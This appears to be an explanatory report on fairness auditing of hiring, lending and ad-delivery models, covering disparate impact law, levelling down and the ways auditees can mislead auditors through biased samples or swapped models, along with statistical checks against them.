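They found two other limits. The size of each group and its share of qualified people restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Finding a fairer model that is just as useful is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Searching is still worthwhile. They show that models with smaller gaps exist in most reasonable settings, and in some of their tests, randomly generated alternatives had smaller gaps on unseen data, sometimes without being less useful to the company.

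Gillis and colleagues search more systematically among linear models, which add up weighted features. Their method either finds a model with a smaller gap or proves that no linear model has one. To protect the lender's profits, the alternative must not refuse more people who would repay or approve more who would default. A lender could use such a proof in its defence, but the proof holds only for linear models and the data used in the search.

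### Where the doctrine stands in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, although Congress has not repealed the statutes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, dropped the doctrine for credit in April through a rule with an effective date of 21 July (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig said it was unclear whether courts would agree with the bureau's reading of the law (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026), and a civil rights group has sued to overturn the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate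 impact*, 2026).

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced plans in January to rescind its disparate impact regulations. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026) advises landlords and lenders to keep checking for discriminatory effects, because court precedent still allows disparate impact claims.

The Office of Legal Counsel opinion that called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional would also make the third step much harder for plaintiffs in employment cases. They would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account, and a reasonable dispute about effectiveness or cost would favour the employer. A test of two models on a few hundred people will nearly always leave room for such a dispute. The opinion also treats a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if the employer made it to alter the racial balance.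 By that reasoning, an employer that chose the model with the smallest racial gap from several equally accurate ones might be breaking the law.

But the opinion does not bind courts. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned employers in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that they can still be liable. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and state-law claims are still possible. Federal regulators are unlikely to impose a duty to search soon, but a rejected applicant can still present an alternative model in court.

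### Checking a score before and after use

Repeating the split is the easiest protection against a test set that favors a model by chance. Ten splits of the Boston data would have shown that logistic regression was a poor choice. An auditor with the code and training data can repeat the split by changing the random seed, the number that controls how the software shuffles the records. The analyst should also record which group did better each time, so that chance errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. But ten splits give the average gap for a training method, and the one model the developer uses may have a larger or smaller gap.

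Fresh data is a better check on that one model. The developer sets some records aside before training anything, chooses among the versions with the rest, and scores the winner once on the untouched records. In the example with 20 versions, this second score would average 0.15, the true gap. The score also needs a confidence interval, and estimating the gap to within 2 percentage points either way would take about 4,600 men and 4,600 women. Many employers will never have that many applicants, so an honest report from them would give a wide interval. The developer can't use an interval from the test that picked the winner instead, because it is centred on the lucky score.

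A regulator could hold the fresh data instead. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest adapting the stress tests used on banks, so that the regulator runs a company's model on a hypothetical population the company has not seen. A company that could submit models repeatedly might learn to fit even a secret test, so they recommend changing the test regularly or using several. They also recommend that companies preregister their tests and record every analysis they ran before choosing a model. An auditor who knows that a developer trained 100 versions can treat the best score with suspicion.

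These checks cannot cover every way the applicants might change, so someone has to keep measuring once the tool is in use. An employer can calculate selection rates from its live decisions if it knows each applicant's group. Error rates are harder to calculate, as Laufer and colleagues point out, because a loan can take years to repay and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender that chose a model for its equalised odds difference may therefore be unable to check that score later. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend a simple tool for vendors whose customers differ widely. It lets each customer run the fairness test on its own data, and label a small sample by hand if the outcomes are missing.

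## Meeting a fairness target without treating people better

An impact ratio can be accurate on the live system and still be little evidence of whether anyone is better off. It compares two groups' selection rates, so it improves whenever those rates get closer, whatever the reason.

The hiring tool selects 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. The employer could meet the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, by inviting only 187 men. The men's rate would fall to 0.374, and 0.3/0.374 is 0.80, but 63 men would lose an interview and no woman would gain one. The employer could instead keep all 250 men and add 50 women chosen at random from the 350 the tool rejected. That also gives a ratio of 0.8, but only 130 of the 350 are qualified, so about 19 of the 50 would be. The table compares both routes with a better one, in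 which the employer finds 50 qualified women. It assumes that the employer drops the 63 men at random.

| | Impact ratio | Selection rate (men / women) | True positive rate (men / women) | False positive rate (men / women) | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 63 fewer men | 0.80 | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.12 |
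| 50 more women, at random | 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 more qualified women | 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.12 |

Judged by the ratio and the equalised odds difference, inviting fewer men is as good as finding 50 qualified women.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term levelling down for cases where a better-off group loses something and nobody else gains. If the employer has room for exactly 400 interviews, it can reach 0.8 by inviting 222 men and 178 women. This is redistribution rather than levelling down, because 28 women take the places of the 28 men who lose out.

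Levelling down happens because demographic parity requires equal selection rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be. A tool can satisfy it by selecting everybody or nobody. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that comes close enough to parity, and changing decisions on borderline cases reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have borderline cases, so rejecting a few borderline men and accepting a few borderline women reduces accuracy less than accepting enough women to match the men's original rate.

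In medicine this could be dangerous. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers could flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remained, they could close it by marking some white patients as low risk. Doctors would then miss more cancers in white patients without catching any more in Black patients.

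In the introductory example from Fairlearn, run on US income data with a slightly more flexible model, enforcing each of three fairness criteria raised the relevant rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit showed the same pattern. The worse-off group gained, so this is not pure levelling down. But another method raised women's selection rate just as far without lowering men's, so the men's loss was avoidable. Most of these results come from training data, and results on unseen data are expected to be noisier. In a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, however, most of the fairness methods tested narrowed the gap by lowering the true positive rate for every group.

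One remedy is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set level, such as a selection rate of 0.4. Inviting fewer men doesn't help an employer meet this requirement. But someone has to choose the minimum, and narrowing the gap between groups to a given size this way usually reduces accuracy more. Inviting 50 women at random would also satisfy a minimum selection rate, so it would be sensible to set a minimum true positive rate as well.

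Some papers defend parity constraints. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity where the outcome labels are untrustworthy, because selection rates, unlike true positive rates, do not depend on those labels. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats group criteria as checks for structural injustice between groups, not as a demand for equality regardless of the consequences, but concedes that enforcing them can still level down, making some people worse off and no one better off.

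Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that parity metrics are useful for diagnosis, and they accept levelling down when it serves a larger purpose. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. An employer who drops 63 men merely to pass a test serves no larger purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that machine learning developers rarely give any reason for levelling down, and often don't know they have done it.

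### Who gains from a fairness constraint

The best evidence from a system in real use concerns Meta's advertising. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, Meta agreed to make the mix of people who see each ad resemble the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement measures this mix by impressions, the number of times an ad appears. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

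Researchers bought 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which turns on Meta's balancing system. In all 18 comparisons by race, the imbalance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the system also cut the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the average cost of reaching them by 12.02%. For a hair product ad that normally goes mostly to Black women, both racial groups lost exposure in four of six comparisons.

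Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's target mix, so they estimated it from the ads that ran with the system switched on. The low imbalance is therefore partly a product of their method. The fall in reach does not depend on that estimate, but it was measured on small ads that each ran for one day on $20. The two ads in a pair also went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the fall. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so balancing the audience did not require the loss of reach.

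Simulations suggest that the effect of a fairness target depends on what else the rules require. In a simulated ad platform in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a parity constraint made men worse off and left women no better off. When the platform also had to show as many of the important ads as before, the platform bore the loss, and neither group was made worse off to achieve parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether meeting a standard is worth the burden. In one example, stronger incentives let both groups satisfy four fairness criteria together. In another, with different burdens, equality required discouraging the advantaged group from meeting the standard.

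### Choosing the wrong people from the right group

Selecting women at random is careless, but an employer could also deliberately select unqualified women. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which someone picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. If the employer added 50 unqualified women, the ratio would still be 0.8, but only 120 of the 200 women invited (60%) would be qualified, compared with 80% of the men. The employer could then cite the interviews as evidence that women make weaker candidates. Choosing the 50 at random has a milder version of the same effect, with about 69% of the women invited being qualified.

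Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. Their source is a private conversation, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens. Employers can also pass over the best candidates through ignorance. Suppose that the most talented students in one group usually go into engineering and those in a second group go into finance. An employer who recruits economists from both groups at equal rates would get strong candidates from the second group and weaker ones from the first.

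They propose that a system should treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the chances of each outcome for person x, D measures the difference between two people's chances, and d(x, y) is how much the two people differ for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a man and a woman are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 5 percentage points. An employer could not then invite qualified men and pass over equally qualified women. Agreeing on d is difficult, and a biased d would bring the bias back. Without an agreed d, an auditor can still compare the qualifications of the people selected and rejected in each group.

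### Calibrated scores that leave out information

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that a lender can meet this standard and still discriminate by ignoring useful information.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is 15% or less. In the north of a city, 100 Black and 400 white people apply, and 10% of each group would default. In the south, 400 Black and 100 white people apply, and 20% of each group would default. If the bank checked credit histories, it would find that every applicant's risk is either 5% or 25%. In both racial groups, three-quarters of northern applicants and one-quarter of southern applicants have the lower risk.

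| What the bank uses | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code only | 100 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 50 |
| Credit history | 175 of 500 | 325 of 500 | 25 |

The zip code score is perfectly calibrated, because in both groups 10% of northern applicants and 20% of southern applicants default. Yet the bank refuses 100 Black applicants in the south whose risk is only 5%, and lends to 100 white applicants in the north whose risk is 25%. It makes the same number of loans but has twice as many defaults. The scheme resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, though an inexperienced developer could produce the same score by accident. An auditor can test for it by checking whether information the bank already holds would predict default much better than the zip code score does.

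### Error rates when risks differ

Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticize error rates as a measure of fairness. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk of reoffending, which is either 10% or 50%, and detains everyone whose risk is above 25%. The higher risk applies to 50 of 100 defendants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. Among those who would not reoffend, the court detains 25 of 70 in group A (36%) and 10 of 82 in group B (12%). These false positive rates differ by 24 points even though the court applied the same rule to everyone and had the best possible information.

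A group's false positive rate can also improve when the group's situation gets worse. If the police arrested 30 more low-risk members of group A for minor offences, the court released all 30, and 27 of them did not reoffend, the group's rate would fall from 36% to 26% (25 of 97).

In the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equalising false positive rates would require changing a 25% detention threshold to 17% for one group and 31% for the other. (The paper gives the 17% threshold for Black defendants, but its argument only makes sense if that threshold is for white defendants.) They argue that this could harm both groups, because the court would detain more low-risk white defendants and Black communities would suffer more crime from the people it released.

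Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates would encourage developers to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that using worse information can also equalize error rates. They made the scores of Black defendants less precise by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal when the scores were barely better than chance, ranking a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 57% of the time, compared with 76% before.

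But their argument depends on trustworthy risk estimates, which arrest records may not provide. It also doesn't justify the hiring tool's gap in true positive rates, since equal shares of men and women are qualified.

### Removing the protected attribute

An employer that deletes sex from its data may not avoid these problems, because other features, such as career gaps, hobbies or past employers, can act as proxies for it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that if the remaining features together reveal a person's sex, a model can use them to do anything it could have done with sex as an input.

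Some methods use the protected attribute in training, to reduce the gap between groups, but not when making decisions. They appeal to developers because the law restricts explicit use of the attribute. In a made-up hiring dataset, past employers had considered only work experience. Men had more of it, and women tended to have longer hair. One such method made men's and women's hiring rates nearly equal by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with over 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

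Lipton and colleagues then tested the method on real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to imitate past bias. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, but five of the 43 applicants whom the method newly rejected were women whose other features resembled those of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that such a method would favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This would also disadvantage women in the male-dominated fields.

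Openly using sex to set a separate cut-off for each group worked better. It kept the best-qualified people in each group ahead of the rest and brought the ratio close to 1, while reducing accuracy by less than one point. The method that didn't use sex at decision time reached a ratio of at most 0.776. However, separate cut-offs carry a legal risk because they treat people differently based on a protected attribute.

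Ignoring sex can also harm women directly. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict the protected attribute from the model's inputs. Features that predict sex but not job performance are especially suspect, because adding them helps a developer reach parity with these methods.

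### What to report beside the ratio

An auditor should start with each group's selection rate. In one of Lipton and colleagues' tests, a model predicted which customers would leave a company, and a fairness constraint raised the ratio of the protected group's selection rate to the other group's from 49% to 84%. The protected group's rate rose only from 15% to 16%, while the other group's fell from 30% to 19%. The arithmetic would be the same for interviews, although these predictions didn't benefit anyone. A small gap can also mislead when selection rates are high. In the lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), one lender had a small gap in approvals only because it approved nearly everyone.

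The report should also give each group's error rates, or the confusion matrix behind them, and note who decided what "qualified" means. These figures would reveal that the 50 women were chosen at random. Where one person can receive several impressions or offers, the auditor should count people instead. The outside reviewer of Meta's settlement received data on impressions but not on costs, so could not have found that reaching people had become more expensive.

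Finally, the auditor should compare the system before and after the fairness adjustment and count how many people in each group gained or lost. For the employer who invited fewer men, the auditor would find that 63 men lost an interview and no women gained one. The comparison requires the developer to keep the unadjusted model and run both versions on the same applicants. Outsiders can sometimes make a similar comparison, as Imana and colleagues did by buying each ad twice.

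## Giving the auditor an unrepresentative sample

Auditors calculate selection rates, error rates and before-and-after counts from records that the auditee usually supplies. An employer that hands over an unrepresentative set of records can change all these figures without changing its hiring tool.

### How the choice of records changes the score

Suppose a group's true selection rate is s, and the records of selected people are k times as likely to enter the audit sample as the records of rejected people. The auditor should then expect to see a selection rate of

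ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If k is 1, this equals s, and the sample rate is correct on average. The hiring tool selects 150 of 500 women, so s is 0.3. If the employer withholds only the records of 200 rejected women, k is 2.33 and the women's rate appears to be 0.5, the same as the men's. A much milder imbalance would be enough for the tool to appear to meet the four-fifths rule. With a k of 1.3 for women and 0.8 for men, the sample rates would be about 0.36 and 0.44.

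True and false positive rates change in the same way, since they are selection rates among qualified and unqualified people. Predictive values change if the sample contains too many of the selected people who turned out well. SHAP values also depend on the records the analyst uses to calculate them.

A sample can be unrepresentative without any dishonesty. Suppose the employer saves space by deleting half of the rejected men's applications and half of the rejected women's, but keeps the files of everyone it selected. The remaining records would show 250 of 375 men selected and 150 of 325 women, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.69.

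### What 200 records can prove

Suppose the auditor asks for records on 100 men and 100 women. An honest random sample would show about 50 men and 30 women selected. The employer instead sends a sample with 45 men and 36 women selected, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8 and the tool passes.

A supervisor who can see all 1,000 records knows that the true gap in selection rates is 0.20, whereas the gap in the sample is 0.09. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the supervisor needs the standard error of the gap:

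√[(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) × 400/499] ≈ 0.061

The factor 400/499 is there because the sample uses up a fifth of each group's records, which leaves less room for chance. The sample's gap is 0.11/0.061 = 1.8 standard errors from the truth. A 95% test raises an alarm only beyond 1.96, so the sample passes as honest. The same distortion is much easier to detect in a larger sample:

| Records per sex | Men / women selected | Standard error of the gap | Distance from the true gap | Smallest gap that would pass |
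|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 / 36 | 6.1 points | 1.8 standard errors | 8 points |
| 200 | 90 / 72 | 3.7 points | 3.0 standard errors | 13 points |
| 400 | 180 / 144 | 1.5 points | 7.2 standard errors | 17 points |

The supervisor could also make the test stricter. An employer has a reason only to shrink the gap, so the supervisor could test only whether the sample understates it, with a cut-off of 1.64 standard errors. The sample of 200 people would then fail.

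But these tests assume that the employer drew only one sample. About 3.5% of random samples of this size would show a ratio of 0.8 or more by luck. An employer that drew 30 samples and sent the auditor the best one would have about a two-in-three chance of meeting the rule, for the same reason that the best of 20 models looks fairer than it is.

Even an honestly drawn sample of this size is weak evidence. If the auditor found that the tool had selected 50 men and 30 women, the 95% interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.44 to 0.83, so the auditor could not be sure the tool breaks the four-fifths rule. With 200 of each sex, the interval would run from 0.49 to 0.73.

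### Samples that look right in other respects

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) considered a decision-maker who publishes part of its data, along with its decisions, as proof of fairness. The decision-maker can make unfair decisions look fair by choosing how many people to include from each combination of group and decision. If it does this crudely, the fraud may be detectable because the ages or zip codes in the sample may not match those of the people who applied. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can choose the records so that such features stay close to the original data.

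One experiment simulated 1,000 loan applicants, with a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. The lender published 200 records that showed a gap of less than 10 points. A checker compared the incomes in those records with the incomes of 200 other applicants. At the lender's best setting, the checker's tests flagged the published records about 5% of the time, as often as they would flag an honest sample. The researchers also hid much of the racial gap in COMPAS scores by choosing 2,000 of 4,000 records. The chosen defendants resembled a separate group of defendants as closely as a random sample did.

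However, the checker in these experiments could not see the decisions about the comparison group. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tried the same method on income data against a supervisor who could see all the decisions, and only 5 of 10,000 samples escaped detection. The test is somewhat unfair to the method, which aims for complete parity rather than the largest improvement that would go unnoticed.

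### Comparing the sample with the full data

Lafargue and colleagues describe an audit with three parties. The auditee holds the full data and the model, and chooses which records to disclose. The auditor calculates the impact ratio from those records alone. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full data and check the auditor's work. The auditee is liable if its model is unfair, and also if its sample does not let the auditor detect the unfairness.

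With the full data, the supervisor can simply calculate the true ratio. The tests matter for the separate question of whether the auditee sent a misleading sample. They treat a sample as honest if it is close enough to the full data, and Lafargue and colleagues measure closeness in four ways:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For yes-or-no decisions within one group, this is the difference in selection rates. |
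| Wasserstein | How far records would have to move, in total, to turn one set of data into the other. |
| Kullback–Leibler | How much the share of each kind of record differs. It is infinite if the sample contains a kind of record that the full data lacks. |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Whether records in the sample resemble one another more than they resemble the full data. |

For the last three, the supervisor draws many random samples from the full data, each the same size as the auditee's sample, and measures how far each is from the full data. If the auditee's sample is further away than 95% of the random samples, the supervisor rejects it.

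If the supervisor looks only at sex and decision, the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the hiring tool is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the four combinations, where p is a combination's share of the sample and q is its share of the full data. The sample with 45 men and 36 women selected has a divergence of 0.0066. About 20% of honestly drawn samples would have a larger divergence, but only about 7% would have a gap at least as far from the true one. A general measure of distance can therefore be a weaker check than a direct test of the disputed number.

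Lafargue and colleagues used seven tests. They ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test once and each of the last three tests twice, once on every feature and once on only the protected attribute and the decision. They trained neural networks on seven public datasets, then looked among the samples that passed all seven tests for the one with the highest impact ratio. The auditee in their study knew which tests the supervisor would use and could draw 100 samples at each setting.

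| What the model predicted | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (older census data) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health insurance | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
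| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On three of the seven datasets, the auditee could reach 0.8 undetected at both sample sizes. Two of those had true ratios of almost 0.7, so a small distortion was enough. The third, the fraud data, is more worrying because its true ratio was 0.35. Only about 1% of the accounts were fraudulent, so a sample of 2,000 would contain roughly 20 positive predictions, and swapping a few records could change the ratio greatly. A supervisor should therefore set a minimum number of positive decisions in each group as well as a minimum number of records.

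The tests limited the manipulation on the other four datasets, where no undetected sample came close to 0.8. On three datasets, the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample in which the researchers had altered people's details instead of just choosing whose records to include. Leaving out the two maximum mean discrepancy tests barely changed the results.

An honest auditee might also fail. Lafargue and colleagues reject a sample that fails any of the seven tests, each at the 95% level. If the tests were independent, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower. Still, a failed test is a reason to ask for more records and doesn't by itself prove fraud.

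Lafargue and colleagues advise supervisors to combine several tests, but consider a larger sample the most effective protection. They also tell auditors not to let the auditee choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full data or request more of it.

### Who should draw the sample

If the auditor draws the sample, the employer cannot favour convenient records or keep redrawing until it gets a good result. The employer would give the auditor a numbered list of all 1,000 applications, the auditor would pick 200 numbers at random, and the employer would hand over those files. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests a version that can require fewer records, in which the auditor shuffles the available records, checks them one at a time, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. To compare true positive rates, the auditor draws only from people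 who were actually qualified, so that no check is wasted on someone the rates don't cover.

But the list has to be complete. A random draw from a list that leaves out 200 rejected women is as misleading as a sample the employer picked by hand. The auditor can look for gaps in the application numbers or compare the length of the list with the job site's count of applicants. Independent data about similar people would also help, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn in *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* against relying on a public dataset, because a company can use the same dataset to fool the auditor.

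Auditors of public spending already choose their own samples. *Methodology for the selection of the sample of operations*, an article in the EU rules on regional and other funds, makes the audit authority responsible for the sampling method. For spending from 2021 to 2027, the European Commission has added ready-made standard methods that authorities can use.

The EU's rules for large online platforms, a looser model, require platforms to give their auditors all relevant data, and require auditors to use a representative sample and justify its size and method. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues explain these rules in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), where they also review 19 early reports and find large differences in how much the reports disclose. In their own risk assessments, Snapchat described daily random samples with a margin of error of 5 points, YouTube mentioned "statistically significant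 samples" without giving their size, and Meta mentioned only "continuous testing". These reports mostly concern harmful content, but a fairness report that leaves out the same details is just as hard to check.

For a tool with 1,000 applicants, the simplest solution is to use every record. Calculating selection rates for 1,000 people takes no more work than for 200, and it removes sampling error from any statement about past decisions. Sampling makes more sense when each record needs expensive work, such as an expert's judgment of whether a rejected applicant was qualified.

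### Privacy law and missing records

Auditees often have legal reasons for sharing less. One goal of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is data minimisation, which means sharing only the personal data that a task requires. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to test how such limits affect the results. They used records of about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia and 222,000 people in New York. For the New York records, a model had to predict each person's health insurance status.

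Results became unreliable below about 1,000 records. In the parole data, where the true gap was 7 points against Black people, a quarter of the 500-record samples showed a gap in the opposite direction. That is more than sampling error alone would produce, probably because the researchers also retrained the model and resampled the data in each trial. Removing an important feature before running the model could hide a large gap. Missing values in the disadvantaged group's records made a large gap look only slightly smaller, but they could make a fair model look biased.

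Some organisations offer auditors synthetic data, which software generates to resemble the real records without describing real people. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and all of them understated the disparities. Data from one generator made every system look fair, regardless of the true disparity. An auditor who accepts synthetic data may therefore clear a biased system even if the auditee generated the data in good faith.

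Tables of counts worked much better. The organisation adds a little random noise to each count in each group's confusion matrix, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. At a noise level that Zaccour and colleagues found adequate for 1,000 records, each count for the hiring tool would typically be off by about three people, adding about 0.6 percentage points of error to the gap in selection rates. That is a tenth of the sampling error from a sample of 100 men and 100 women. Tables can also be used in legal disputes. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to compare how a childcare benefit fraud algorithm treated men and women, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

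But the employer fills in the table, so a dishonest one could change the numbers. A supervisor with secure access to the original records would have to check the numbers or calculate them itself. Zaccour and colleagues also want auditors to keep access to individual records, because a table can show a disparity without showing its cause.

Missing demographic data is harder to fix. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose the employer asks on the application form and again at interview, and as a result knows the sex of 80% of the women it selected but only 60% of those it rejected. It selected 120 of the 330 women it can identify, a rate of 0.36 instead of the true rate of 0.3. If the same pattern did not apply to men, the impact ratio would be 0.73 instead of 0.6, and a random sample drawn by the auditor would have the same error. Because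 published audits often have gaps in demographic data, the auditor should at least report how many people are missing from the comparison and how often the tool selected them.

In the US, the full data may not exist, because the EEOC guidelines let employers with many applicants keep only a sample. A supervisor then has nothing to compare the sample with and has to check how the employer chose it.

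### Decisions outside the sample

A well-drawn sample is evidence about the decisions that the auditor could have drawn, and a company may change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse the gap could then become if the company repeats every decision the auditor checked but is free to change the rest. The increase can be at least

(N − B) / s

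where B is the number of records checked, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. For the hiring tool, those are the 250 rejected men and 150 selected women, so N is 400. If the auditor checks 200 records, the gap could grow by at least 200/500 = 0.4, from 20 points to 60.

This is a worst case, in which the company wants to be as unfair as possible and can change any decision. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary types of model, the possible increase was smaller. Checking more records reduced it further but did not eliminate it. To rule out such a change, the auditor needs evidence that the company keeps using the audited model.

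## Showing the auditor one model and using another

Black-box access gives an auditor only weak evidence about the decisions real applicants get. The employer may have connected the auditor to a fairer model than the one it uses, or it may have answered honestly and replaced the model a week later.

A company doesn't even need a second model, because it can override a few answers with a simple rule. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the fewest answers that a company must change to pass a test of selection rates:

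(true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a company whose gap is 1 percentage point too large would need to change only two answers. The hiring tool would select about 100 of the men and 60 of the women, so the employer could reach an impact ratio of 0.8 by changing 20 women's results from rejected to selected.

### The Volkswagen precedent

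Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides in 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that the engine could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers. Their cheating software recognised the official test from its published driving patterns. On the road, it cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2014 the engineers improved the software's ability to recognise a test by having it check the steering wheel angle. Volkswagen told regulators that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

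*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the software went undetected in both the follow-up tests that carmakers run themselves and the laboratory tests by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and Volkswagen then misled regulators about its cause for more than 18 months. The company pleaded guilty in March 2017, and a federal court accepted a penalty of $2.8 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*).

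A week after the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen, it told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions to be expected in normal driving (EPA, 2015). Volkswagen later agreed to test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. AI auditors would find such tests harder to copy. Anyone can buy a car and drive it where the manufacturer isn't watching, but a hiring tool usually runs on a company's own servers, where the company can see every query.

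### Mismatches on online platforms

The closest recent parallel is Meta's handling of scam ads in Japan. Anyone can search for Facebook and Instagram ads in Meta's public Ad Library. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, carried by Carrier Management (2025), showed that Meta knew Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of its work against scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, and the company then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. The documents describe an effort to make scam ads "not findable", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Board Stewardship's *Meta Uses Ad Library To Reduce Visibility Of Problematic Ads* reports that Meta called the clean-up normal monitoring.

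The documents are strong evidence that Meta was trying to do well on the test. But Meta did not invent any search results, and regulators presumably wanted the scams deleted. Meta had concentrated on the searches regulators were likely to make, so the results were a misleading guide to scams elsewhere on its platforms.

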